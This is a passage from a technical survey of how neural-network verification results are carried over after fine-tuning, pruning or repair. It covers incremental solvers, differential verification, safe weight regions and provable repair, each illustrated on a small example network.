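Another approach reuses more of the old argument than just its list of cases. Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues used for the aircraft networks, treats verification as constraint solving. It writes the network as equations, adds the allowed input range and the negation of the specification, and looks for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample. If every case leads to a contradiction, the specification holds. Programs that solve constraints in this way are called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers.

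Some SMT solvers can reuse facts they learned earlier when a user adds or removes constraints. This is little help after a weight update, which can slightly change every equation in the network. In *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023) conclude that the usual way of carrying over learned clauses does not suit this situation. Their solver, DeepInc, instead checks whether each contradiction found in the old search still holds with the new weights.

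On the right half of the small network, for example, the output satisfies y = 1.5 − a·x, and a counterexample would need y to be negative. With *a* = 1, y is always between 0.5 and 1.5, so this equation alone rules out the whole case. With *a* = 1.2, y ranges from 0.3 to 1.5, and the same argument still works. With *a* = 1.6, the range starts at −0.1, so the equation no longer rules out the case.

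In a larger network, the equation that produces the contradiction may appear only after the solver has rearranged the others many times. DeepInc saves the information needed to reach it again quickly. For each case that the old search ruled out, it follows these steps:

1. It repeats the old choices about which ReLUs are on and which are off.
2. It rearranges the new network's equations so that they are solved for the same variables as before. This takes ordinary Gaussian elimination and avoids the old solver's trial and error.
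3. It finds the equation that gave the contradiction and tightens the limits on the variables in it, using linear programming.
4. It checks whether the two sides of the equation can still be equal within those limits. If they cannot, the case is closed.

If the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc looks for one in the new network by searching the case that contained the old counterexample, and then nearby cases.

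Yang and colleagues built DeepInc on Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They report that when the changes were not large, DeepInc was faster than solving from scratch in most cases. It was sometimes faster by several orders of magnitude when the specification held both before and after the change. Where it was slower, they found signs that a numerically small modification had substantially changed the network's behaviour. The size of an update is therefore an imperfect guide to how much of the old proof can be reused.

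They also used DeepInc while repairing networks, to check whether changing the weights had fixed the violated specification. Repair is closer to fine-tuning than quantization is, because its purpose is to change what the network does. But unlike ordinary fine-tuning, their method limits how far the weights may move, so that other properties are likely to still hold.

### Learned conflicts and where they stop being valid

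The methods above use the old search to guide the new one but still check everything again. Keeping some of the old search's conclusions would save more time. Elsaleh and colleagues do this in Marabou by reusing learned conflicts, which are combinations of on and off units that the verifier has already ruled out. These conflicts remain valid when the network stays the same and the allowed inputs or forbidden outputs shrink, as explained in the first section.

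In the small network, the inputs to h1 and h2 cannot both be positive, so having both positive is a conflict. Marabou passes such conflicts to a SAT solver, a program for problems like the 3-SAT lists described earlier. At each later step, the SAT solver compares the current choices with the stored conflicts. If the choices include a forbidden combination, the verifier drops the case. If they include all but one part of it, the remaining unit must take the other state, so the verifier does not have to split on that unit. For example, once the verifier assumes that the input to h1 is positive, it can infer that the input to h2 is not.

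Elsaleh and colleagues tried this on three tasks that involve many questions about one network:

- They searched for the largest pixel change that each of 1,000 digit images could tolerate. The search moves between larger and smaller changes, and each query inherits conflicts only from queries that allowed larger ones. The average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images settled within the time limit rose from 160 to 185.
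- They verified conditions used to train a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller. When a query timed out, they divided its input range in two and passed the conflicts on to both halves. On the 491 queries that needed this, the average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, which is the 1.9x speedup in their headline.
- They looked for small sets of pixels that determine how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that could be reused, and for these the final sets were less than 1% smaller on average.

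Even on a fixed network, a conflict found for a narrow range of inputs may be false for a wider one. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), the queries often widen, because each success allows the next query to vary more of the image. The paper's tool reuses branches from earlier queries. This is safer than reusing conflicts because the branches, like IVAN's leaves, still cover all the inputs even if the old bounds no longer apply.

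New weights cause a more basic problem because the same input may switch on different units after fine-tuning. The soundness proof in Elsaleh and colleagues' paper relies on the input switching on the same units in both queries. It supposes that an input satisfies the narrower query with a combination of active and inactive units already found impossible for the broader query. That input would then satisfy the broader query with the same combination, which contradicts the earlier finding.

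For example, suppose training changes the second hidden unit of the small network to h2 = ReLU(0.1 − x). For inputs between 0 and 0.1, both units now receive positive numbers. The old conflict rules this out, so a verifier that kept it would skip those inputs without checking them. The specification happens to hold there, but in a larger network the skipped region could contain a violation, and the verifier would then wrongly report that the specification holds. Reusing a conflict that is no longer true can therefore make the result unsound, whereas reusing a bad split from an old tree only slows the search.

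Conflicts can still help with re-certification if the verifier learns them again for each version. A new version often needs many related proofs, such as robustness at several sizes of pixel change or one property over a divided input range. The verifier has to run the broadest query first, with no conflicts to reuse, but it can start from the previous version's pruned tree. It can then reuse any conflicts found in that query for the narrower ones.

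## Proving that the new network stays close to the old one

Differential verification bounds how far the outputs of the two networks can differ on the same input. If that bound is smaller than the margin by which the old network satisfied the property, the new network satisfies it too. In the small network, raising *a* from 1 to 1.2 changes the output by −0.2·h1. Since h1 is always between 0 and 1, y falls by at most 0.2. In the old network y was at least 0.5, so in the new one it is at least 0.3.

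The same reasoning works for any network. If the old version meets a specification with margin m, and no output moves by more than ε on the specification's inputs, the new version meets it with a margin of at least m − ε. But if the specification compares two outputs, such as by requiring that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, the margin may shrink by up to 2ε because the two scores can move in opposite directions.

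A single bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ carries over every specification that the old network met, on inputs where it met them by a large enough margin. A team with ten specifications may therefore need one comparison instead of ten new proofs. Teams can also compare the networks when nobody can write a specification, as with recognising dogs, because the old network serves as the reference. However, the new network then inherits the old one's mistakes.

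### Two kinds of equivalence

Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the set. They are Top-1 equivalent if, for each input in the set, the same output has the highest score in both networks, so both assign the same label.

ε-equivalence and label agreement do not imply each other. Suppose the small network labels an input "high" when y is at least 1 and "low" otherwise. With *a* = 1, the label is "high" for x from −0.5 to 0.5. With *a* = 1.2, the upper end moves to about 0.42. The two versions are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.2, but they disagree on every input between 0.42 and 0.5. Conversely, doubling all of a classifier's scores changes none of its labels, however much the scores change.

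Deciding either property is coNP-complete. This means that finding an input on which the networks differ is NP-complete, and proving that no such input exists is the mirror image of that problem. Earlier work had established this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved it for Top-1 equivalence. They start from an ordinary verification problem, which asks whether any input to a single network satisfies a list of conditions. They then build two networks:

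- One always gives its highest score to class 1.
- The other computes a number d that is negative only if the input satisfies every condition, and it outputs d and −d as its two scores. It therefore prefers class 2 exactly when d is negative.

The two networks disagree somewhere if and only if the original problem has a solution. So in the worst case, comparing two networks is as hard as verifying one. The hope in practice is that an updated network resembles its predecessor closely enough to make the comparison easy.

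### Why separate analyses give loose bounds

Bounds on the difference can be far too loose when they come from the obvious method, which is to compute each network's output range and subtract one range from the other. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) shows this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the ranges gives a difference between −4.1 and 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size.

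The small network has the same problem. Its output lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when *a* = 1, and between 0.3 and 1.5 when *a* = 1.2. Both ranges are exact, but subtracting them gives a maximum fall of 1.2, six times the real maximum of 0.2. This happens because the subtraction compares the new network's output at x = 1 with the old network's output at x = 0, although both networks always receive the same x.

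Joining the two networks into one that computes their difference is of limited help, because a standard verifier still approximates each ReLU separately and loses track of which units in the two networks correspond. Paulsen and colleagues asked two existing tools to prove that a network was equivalent to an identical copy of itself. One timed out after several hours, and the other could not have succeeded even with unlimited time. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

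### Carrying the difference through the layers

ReluDiff pairs each unit in the old network with its counterpart in the new one and bounds the difference between them, layer by layer. At each weight it uses an identity:

w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h

Here w and h are the old weight and the value passing through it, and w′ and h′ are the new ones. The first term on the right is the difference carried over from earlier layers, scaled by the new weight. The second is the difference added by the change in this weight. If the networks are identical, both terms are zero at every layer, which is why the identical copy was easy.

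Suppose training raises the weight into h1 from 1 to 1.1 and also raises *a* from 1 to 1.2. The difference passes through the small network as follows:

1. The input to h1 changes from x to 1.1x. The difference is 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1.
2. The unit is unstable in both versions. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the two values of h1 also differ by at most 0.1.
3. The product a·h1 changes by 1.2·(h1′ − h1) + 0.2·h1, which lies between −0.12 and 0.32. The network subtracts this product, so y rises by at most 0.12 and falls by at most 0.32.

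The margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18, which equals the new output at x = 1. Subtracting the two output ranges would have allowed a fall of 1.32 and proved nothing. The possible rise of 0.12 never happens, and appears only because step 2 allows h1 to shrink, which it never does.

Only a decrease in y can violate a specification like y ≥ 0. Lowering *a* to 0.4 fails the last-layer test, but the signed bound shows that y can only increase, so the old guarantee still holds in full.

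The ReLU step is where most of the looseness enters. If a unit is active in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is inactive in both, the difference becomes zero. Trouble starts with unstable units, for which ReluDiff often has to replace a formula in terms of the inputs with fixed numbers. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep more of the formula by using sloping bounds instead of flat ones. They also give the difference at selected units a name of its own, so that errors introduced there can partly cancel in later layers. Their example is a network with two inputs between −2 and 2, compared with a copy whose weights they rounded to whole numbers:

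| Method | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Analyse each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Sloping bounds | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Sloping bounds and named differences | −1.65 to 1.18 |

If the bound is still too loose, these tools split the input range. ReluDiff chooses which input to split by how differently each input affects the two networks, since one that affects both equally contributes little to the difference between them. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 closeness properties, and no other tool in the comparison proved more than 413. Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff.

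### Results on pruned and retrained networks

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, follows the same plan but uses zonotopes as bounds, writing each value as a weighted sum of variables that range from −1 to 1. It tracks the old network, the new network and their difference together. The two networks share the variables that describe the input, so those terms can cancel when one network's value is subtracted from the other's.

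The clearest evidence for the approach comes from comparing results with and without explicit tracking of the difference. On a digit classifier with 5% of its units removed, VeryDiff proved 352 cases of ε-equivalence with tracking and 23 without it. Teuber and colleagues also pruned digit classifiers more heavily and then trained them further to regain accuracy, which is closer to fine-tuning. There VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 cases with tracking and 106 without. Even with tracking, it found counterexamples in 310 cases and left about three quarters undecided within its two-minute limit.

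Tracking the difference did not help with Top-1 equivalence. On the retrained classifiers, it reduced the number of proofs from 1,433 to 1,401 and made a typical proof slower. Teuber and colleagues argue that this would happen with any kind of bound. Top-1 equivalence covers inputs on which the old network's preferred class is barely ahead. When the lead is almost zero, a difference bound that allows it to shrink at all cannot rule out a change of label. The small network's label has this problem near x = 0.5.

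Their remedy is to require the same label only where the old network was confident. They call this δ-Top-1 equivalence, where δ is the lowest confidence that counts. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. A confidence of at least δ implies that the top score leads every other score by at least

ln(δ / (1 − δ))

For δ = 0.9, the top score's lead is about 2.2. If no score moves by more than 1, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the label stays the same. Confidence gives the classifier a margin that plain Top-1 equivalence lacks.

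The main test used small networks that classify sprays of particles at the Large Hadron Collider, where they must run within a strict time limit. Teuber and colleagues removed 10% to 50% of the units, trained the networks a little more, and checked δ-Top-1 equivalence over various input ranges and confidence levels. VeryDiff proved equivalence in 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved it in 18. On the cases both tools proved, VeryDiff's median speedup was 324.5x.

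That median comes from at most 18 cases, and both tools ran on a single processor thread, although α,β-CROWN is designed to use graphics processors. Tracking the difference also helped less than the headline result suggests, since VeryDiff still proved 73 cases without it, though sometimes far more slowly. The experiment compares ways of proving equivalence, so it does not test whether proving closeness is faster than proving the original specification again.

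Of the 1,600 cases, 1,427 had real counterexamples. Some of these networks had lost about half their accuracy, so the disagreement was not surprising. In tests on networks that classify rice grains, the benefit of tracking the difference shrank as the two networks' weights moved further apart, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

The available equivalence tools also lack a principled argument that their results hold under floating-point rounding, so Teuber and colleagues left quantized networks out of their evaluation. This gap matters because the method is meant to bound small numerical differences.

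### Closeness on most inputs

A closeness proof fails if the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε on even one input. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, consider this too strict for many uses, since it can rule out an efficient compressed network because of a very rare input. Their tool certifies that the outputs stay within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs. It first bounds the difference between the networks by linear formulas, much as NeuroDiff does, and then bounds the probability that the difference exceeds ε on a randomly drawn input. For pruned networks, it replaces each missing unit with one that always outputs 0, so that the layers still match.

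The probability bound uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for how much the difference varies across inputs. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range. Since compression usually changes the output by a small and fairly steady amount, Bernstein's inequality tends to give a tighter bound. But both bounds can be very loose. In one example from the paper, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within ε, and Bernstein's raises this to 23.6%. Solving the example's linear formulas for x directly shows that the figure is at least 77%.

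Li and colleagues measured how far 30 pixels could vary before the guarantee failed on a pruned network for small photographs. Requiring the guarantee to hold for 99.99% of inputs instead of all of them increased this distance by 9% to 20%.

The remaining 0.01% may include the inputs that matter most. A controller that makes ten decisions a second could meet an input from that 0.01% about every 17 minutes. This estimate assumes that real inputs follow the distribution used in the proof, in which each component of an input varies independently. In a photograph, however, neighbouring pixels tend to change together. An attacker could also search for the exceptions.

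A probabilistic certificate cannot transfer a guarantee that has to hold on every input. In the small network, raising *a* from 1 to 1.6 changes the output by at most the old margin of 0.5 on almost 92% of the range. The new version would qualify for a certificate with ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, even though it violates the specification near x = 1.

### Adding up successive updates

Differences accumulate across updates. If each update can lower the output by up to 0.2, a margin of 0.5 can shrink to 0.3 after one update and 0.1 after two. The guarantee does not cover a third update, because the summed bounds allow the output to reach −0.1.

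Whether the specification still holds depends on what the updates did. Three successive increases of 0.2 in *a* break it. If the first update instead raises *a* to 1.2, the second raises *b* to 1.2, and the third returns *a* to 1, the specification still holds, with a lowest output of 0.3. Each of these updates also changes the output by up to 0.2, so the chain of bounds stops proving the specification at the same point as in the first case.

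Comparing the latest version directly with the last one that has its own proof avoids some of this waste. In the example, only *b* differs between those versions, so one comparison gives a bound of 0.2 and a margin of 0.3. Over many updates, however, the weights may drift so far from the old version that the comparison becomes slow or gives a loose bound. A fresh proof of the specification then restores the true margin, and later versions can be compared with the newly proved one. A team could start the fresh proof before the margin runs out, so that updates need not wait for it.

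Other kinds of equivalence behave differently over repeated updates. Full Top-1 equivalence does not weaken, because if the second version always agrees with the first and the third always agrees with the second, the third also agrees with the first. δ-Top-1 equivalence can break after two updates, because the second version may be less confident than the first on some inputs, and the third can then assign those inputs different labels. With probabilistic certificates, the exceptions add up as well as the differences. If each of a hundred updates has a certificate that holds on 99.99% of inputs, the combined guarantee covers only 99% of inputs.

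### When an update is supposed to change behaviour

A proof of closeness suits quantization and pruning, where the developer wants a network that does the same thing with fewer computing resources. An improvement, however, is meant to change what the network does. One of the aircraft networks described earlier gave a wrong advisory on some inputs, and a proof that the retrained network still agreed with it on those inputs would prove that the fault remained. Even pruning changes behaviour enough that, according to Teuber and colleagues, full Top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input range is typically impossible to prove.

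Developers can respond by requiring closeness only on the inputs where safety depends on it. Suppose that only inputs from 0 to 1 matter for safety in the small network, and that training raises *b* from 1 to 1.8. Over the whole range, the output falls by up to 0.8, which is more than the margin. From 0 to 1 it does not change at all, because h2 outputs 0 there. The guarantee carries over to those inputs, and training was free to change the rest. (Engineers face a similar choice with conventional software, where an edited program may have to match its predecessor on some inputs but not others.)

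Proving closeness works well if someone can say which inputs matter. In a larger network, the same units process many inputs, so an improvement in one region is likely to shift the outputs in another, but the shift only has to stay below the margin. If a specification already defines the inputs, however, the developer could prove it again for the new network. Proving closeness is then worthwhile if it is faster or carries over several specifications at once.

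When nobody can specify the inputs on which the two networks must agree, δ-Top-1 equivalence chooses those on which the old network is highly confident. Teuber and colleagues justify this by saying that developers already trust the old network. But networks can be confidently wrong, and on those inputs the requirement would forbid the new network from correcting the mistake. The guarantee can also miss inputs that matter for safety, because a driving system might be least confident in the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous.

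Restricting the inputs does not help when the improvement is to the network's behavior on the safety-relevant inputs. For the faulty aircraft network, a closeness bound could extend the proof about the intruder dead ahead to the retrained version if the margin is large enough. But the old network cannot serve as a reference on the inputs where it gave the wrong advisory, so the developers have to prove the specification directly for those inputs.

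## Changing the weights so that the guarantee holds

The methods described so far take the new weights as given and check whether the specification holds for them. But developers control the training, so they can also aim for weights that satisfy the specification. They can do this in advance, by keeping training inside a set of weights they have already proved safe, or afterwards, by editing a network that failed verification.

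### Keeping training inside a safe region

The lowest output of the small network is 1.5 − a on the right half and 1.5 − b on the left, so the specification y ≥ 0 holds exactly when a ≤ 1.5 and b ≤ 1.5. These limits define a safe parameter region, a set of weight settings that all provably meet the specification. If training produces a = 1.6 and b = 0.7, the nearest point in the region is a = 1.5 and b = 0.7. A developer can use those weights instead without running a verifier, although the margin is 0.

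Wei and Liu's interval networks also cover a range of weights with one proof, but training can leave that range, and the system then builds a new one. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, hold training inside the range and try to make it as large as possible. They call it a "locally invariant domain". This is a connected set T of weight settings, including the current one, such that

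E[φ(θ′)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

Here θ′ is a setting of all the weights, and φ scores the network on one input, with lower scores better. E is the average over the inputs the task produces, and δ is the highest average score the developer will accept. In the experiments, φ measures the error rate, so δ = 0.1 requires at least 90% accuracy.

Under the definition, the guarantee holds as long as the final weights lie in T, even if the training data was poor or an attacker chose it. The developer can therefore update the weights with any training method, then project the result onto T by moving it to the nearest point inside. If T gives each weight its own lower and upper limit, projection just sets any weight that has crossed a limit back to that limit.

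The guarantee covers only the old task. The size of the region matters because a region containing only the current weights would satisfy the definition, but the network could never learn anything new.

### Finding a useful region

The shape of the box matters too. Suppose training can also change the weight w into the first hidden unit, so that h1 = ReLU(w·x). The lowest output on the right half is then 1.5 − a·w, and for positive weights the safe settings are those with a·w ≤ 1.5. The boundary is a curve, which a box cannot follow because it limits each weight separately. One safe box allows a up to 1.5 but w only up to 1, while another allows a up to 1.25 and w up to 1.2. The better choice depends on which weights the next update has to change.

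A zonotope is more flexible than a box because its sides can slant. It could require a + w ≤ 2.44, which keeps a·w below 1.5. That would allow a = 1.04 with w = 1.4, which neither box does. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues name both shapes as options but work out the method for boxes.

Their search adjusts the limits of the box to maximise

size(T) + λ·(δ − error(T))

where error(T) is an upper bound on the average error of every network in the box. It works as follows:

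1. For each sample from the old task, interval arithmetic gives the range of every output score over all the weights in the box.
2. The search assumes the worst combination, with the correct label at its lowest score and every other label at its highest. Averaging over the samples gives error(T).
3. The search changes the limits to increase the total. It also adjusts λ, which sets the penalty for exceeding δ. If the error is too high, λ rises until shrinking the box pays off.
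4. The search needs a smooth measure of accuracy, so it uses the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A final check then computes the lowest ordinary accuracy the bounds allow for the finished box.

This is a primal-dual method, with the box limits as the primal variables and λ as the dual variable. It finds a good box, but not necessarily the largest.

The largest box may not be the most useful. In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room to learn a second task had appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the later growth was in weights that barely affect the output, while the important ones stayed almost fixed. They therefore save several boxes during the search, certify each one, and project an update onto whichever is closest or works best on the new data.

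### An average is not a worst case

The region a ≤ 1.5, b ≤ 1.5 guarantees y ≥ 0 on every input, whereas the regions in these experiments guarantee only average accuracy, a much weaker property. If the small network only had to satisfy y ≥ 0 on 95% of its input range, a could rise to 1.66. As with SimCert's probabilistic certificates, the permitted failures may occur on the inputs that matter most. This weaker kind of guarantee is reasonable for a classifier that should not forget an old task, but not for a collision-avoidance system.

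The average is also an estimate, because nobody can test every input that a task might produce. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality. To claim an error of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, the worst-case error measured on N samples must be no more than

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

At 95% confidence, this leaves an allowance of about 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 samples and 1.2 for 10,000. The samples must be independent draws from the old task that were not used to train the network. Strictly, they should not be used to choose the region either, since a search can overfit the region to its samples.

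In principle, the same search could produce a region for a worst-case specification by bounding the outputs over a set of inputs as well as a set of weights, but those bounds are looser. Even for the small network, the search would need the split at x = 0 to find the region above. A larger network would probably need many splits, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do not test this.

### What the restriction costs

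The clearest figures on new-task accuracy come from a test in which a network learned two handwritten digits, then two more, and had to tell all four apart without being told which pair an image came from. With the basic search, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair raised this to 39%. When the search also had a few samples of the second pair in advance, it could leave room to change the weights that pair would need. Freezing 82.5% of the weights then gave 73% accuracy, though results varied widely between runs.

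Freezing some weights can help because all the weights share the same slack, which leaves more for the others. In the earlier example, fixing *w* at 1 allows *a* to rise to 1.5 instead of 1.25. But freezing too many weights hurts accuracy, which fell to 7% or less on the second pair when 95% of the weights were frozen.

The method is slower than ordinary training, but not prohibitively so. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to search for the region. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

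Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also test their method on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the hate-speech and sentiment tests, they left these models unchanged and trained only one linear layer on top of their outputs. They report useful guarantees on the original task and accuracy on the new one that was often close to that of an unrestricted baseline. But this is the easiest case for interval bounds, which are exact for one linear layer and a fixed input. The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, and the early layers may have almost no room to change. The results therefore do not show that the method could protect a large model during full fine-tuning.

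### Regions over many updates

A network that learns several tasks in turn must keep its weights where the tasks' safe regions overlap. Suppose a second task requires the small network to output at most 0.7 at x = 1, which means a ≥ 0.8. Together with the first specification, this leaves 0.8 ≤ a ≤ 1.5. The overlap is never empty if each new region contains the current weights and training stayed inside the old ones. But it can only shrink, and eventually the network may be unable to learn. Developers who have kept some data from the old tasks can compute a fresh region around the current weights, which may restore some of the lost room.

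*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced this nesting of boxes in a method called InterContiNet. The method first trains the weights inside the previous task's box. It then starts a new box at the largest size that fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. In one test, the network had 95.3% accuracy on its first task and the chosen share was 95%, so its accuracy on that task's training data could not fall below about 90.5%. A higher share protects the old task better but leaves a smaller box for the next task.

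The table shows the average percent accuracy over five tasks after the network had learned them all. Each task used a pair of digits or a pair of object types in small photographs.

| Test | InterContiNet | Ordinary training | Best rival without a guarantee | Training on all tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, told which pair | 98.9 | 96.3 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| Digits, not told | 40.7 | 19.0 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
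| Photographs, told which pair | 72.6 | 64.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Photographs, not told | 19.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 | 82.7 |

These averages combine forgetting old tasks with failing to learn new ones, so they do not separately measure how much the boxes hinder learning new tasks. They show that the boxes work well when tasks are easy to separate and poorly when the network has to distinguish all ten classes. In the easier setting, each pair of classes also has its own output layer, which does not have to stay inside a box.

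Wołczyk and colleagues computed their guarantees on training data, so the guarantees may not hold for new samples from the same task. They also had to avoid batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values using running averages, because nobody can bound how those averages will change later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's boxes are prone to collapse and that its search is numerically unstable. It took 70 seconds in their timing test.

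### Protecting certificates during retraining

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, protect worst-case properties directly. Their certificates record a range for every unit in the network, much like the layer sets that Cheng and Yan recheck after fine-tuning. Instead of fixing a region for the weights in advance, they use the certificates to guide retraining:

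1. They draw a few inputs from each verified specification, label them with the old network, and add them to the new training data.
2. They penalise training when one of the specification's inputs pushes a unit outside its recorded range.
3. They check the certificates after each round of training and try to re-verify any property whose certificate no longer holds.
4. If that fails, they adjust biases to bring the units back into their ranges, widening the ranges where the specification allows it.

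The last step can change the network more than necessary. Suppose retraining raises a to 1.6 in the small network, and the certificate records y between 0.5 and 1.5 on the right half. The output there falls by 1.6 from left to right, so no bias can keep it within a range 1 wide. The specification requires only y ≥ 0, so the method can widen the range to [0, 3]. The bias can then be anywhere from 1.6 to 3, and the method picks the middle, 2.3. The network meets the specification again, but every output rises by 0.8, when 0.1 would have been enough.

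Pham and Sun compared their method with ordinary retraining on four datasets:

| Dataset | Properties kept, ordinary | Properties kept, their method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advisories | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Digits | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Census incomes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

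The aircraft property was the one about the intruder directly ahead. The digit and photograph properties required robustness around single images, and the census properties required the same prediction regardless of gender.

Keeping all 102 properties is a strong result, but the first step, adding training samples, preserved 101 of them on its own. Only one network needed its biases adjusted, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well the method would work if retraining often broke the certificates. The method also does not guarantee in advance that any certificate will survive, because it drops those it cannot restore. The remaining certificates are valid, but the developer learns which they are only after training.

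Keeping the certificates valid interfered little with learning new tasks, but it did not stop the network from forgetting earlier ones. In a longer test, a network learned the ten digits in five pairs, with certificates only for images of 0 and 1. At the end, its accuracy was above 95% on the newest digits, 8 and 9, but 64% on 0, 78% on 1, and zero on 2 through 7. All 25 certificates still held, so a developer who checked only those would have missed that the network had forgotten most of its task. Keeping 20% of the original training data largely solved this problem, raising overall accuracy from 34.2% to 89.5%.

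### Repairing a network that failed

When a network fails its check, developers can train it further on the counterexamples, but this may not fix them and can break other behaviour. Provable repair instead calculates a change to the weights that is certain to correct the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs.

A weight in a ReLU network affects both the values that units compute and which units are on. If a change to the weights switches units on or off, the equations used to calculate that change no longer apply. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two effects by making two copies of the network. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, while the other computes the output. The repair edits one layer of the second copy, so the output changes linearly with the edit. Linear programming can then find the smallest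 edit that meets the requirements or prove that no edit to that layer does.

Suppose fine-tuning has raised a to 1.6 in the small network, and the developers want to fix the violation at x = 1 by adding a number c to the input of h1. In the two-copy version, the output at x = 1 is 1.5 − 1.6(1 + c), so c = −0.0625 raises it from −0.1 to 0. The first copy still turns h1 on at x = 0, but the second copy now passes on −0.0625 there, so the output jumps from 1.5 to 1.6. The output of an ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so verifiers written for ordinary networks may need changes before they can check the repaired one.

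This design can also repair infinitely many inputs at once. The units of a ReLU network divide the input set into pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. The edit doesn't move the pieces, so a linear requirement holds throughout a piece if it holds at the corners. For the small network, checking x = −1, x = 0 from both sides, and x = 1 is enough. The repair therefore needs no separate proof for the inputs it covers.

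Sotoudeh and Thakur tried this on the faulty aircraft network from the first section. The specification it violates covers a five-dimensional set of inputs, but their method for finding the pieces worked only in one or two dimensions on networks of that size, so they repaired ten flat slices through the set. The repair took 21 seconds, and every input on those slices now gets an allowed advisory. It also fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other known counterexamples, but the remaining 290 still violate the specification, so the repaired network would fail re-certification.

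### Damage to other inputs

Researchers measure the damage a repair causes by "drawdown", the fall in accuracy on inputs that the repair was not meant to affect. Minimising the edit to the weights tends to limit drawdown but cannot rule it out, because a small change to a weight can alter the outputs for many inputs.

On the aircraft network, the repair caused no errors on 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly before, while fine-tuning caused 650. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repaired a photograph classifier so that it correctly classified all 752 images in a set chosen to fool such networks. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with at least 13.4 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did better at recognising digits in fog. The better of two fine-tuning settings raised accuracy on new foggy images by 60 points and lowered accuracy on fog-free images by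 3.2. The repair raised accuracy on new foggy images by 43 to 46 points and lowered it on fog-free images by 2.4 to 5.9, depending on the layer repaired. Unlike fine-tuning, the repair came with a proof that the network would classify the 100 images it covered correctly at every level of fog.

*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, APRNN, that avoids the second copy. APRNN requires units to keep the same on or off state at the repaired inputs, which again makes the problem linear. It can edit the weights of one layer and the biases of that layer and all later ones. The extra requirements may rule out repairs that would have worked, so APRNN may find no repair even when one exists. Tao and colleagues report that it is faster, scales better and generalises better than earlier provable repair tools.

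One of their examples also shows how a repair can cause unwanted changes at other inputs. A network with one input outputs 0.25 at x = −1.5 and −0.25 at x = −0.5, and both outputs should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The smallest repair changes one weight from −1 to −0.4 and the output bias from −0.5 to −0.2. Both outputs are then within the range, but the new bias also raises the output by 0.3 for every positive x, where no repair was needed.

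REASSURE, the method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021), keeps changes local by adding a small patch network for the linear piece that contains the fault. A simple patch for the small network with a = 1.6 would add 1.6·ReLU(x − 0.9375) to the output. This keeps y at 0 wherever it would have been negative and changes nothing else. However, the patch adds a unit that the old proof does not cover.

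Repair also works on newer kinds of network. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, presents a method that guarantees correct labels for a chosen set of images without changing the network's architecture. The guarantee does not cover any other images.

### Whether repair and re-checking must end

When a repair covers only some of the inputs in a specification, developers have to run the verifier again. If it finds another counterexample, they add it to the list of inputs to fix, repair the network and repeat. An incremental verifier, such as Yang and colleagues' DeepInc, can make each check faster.

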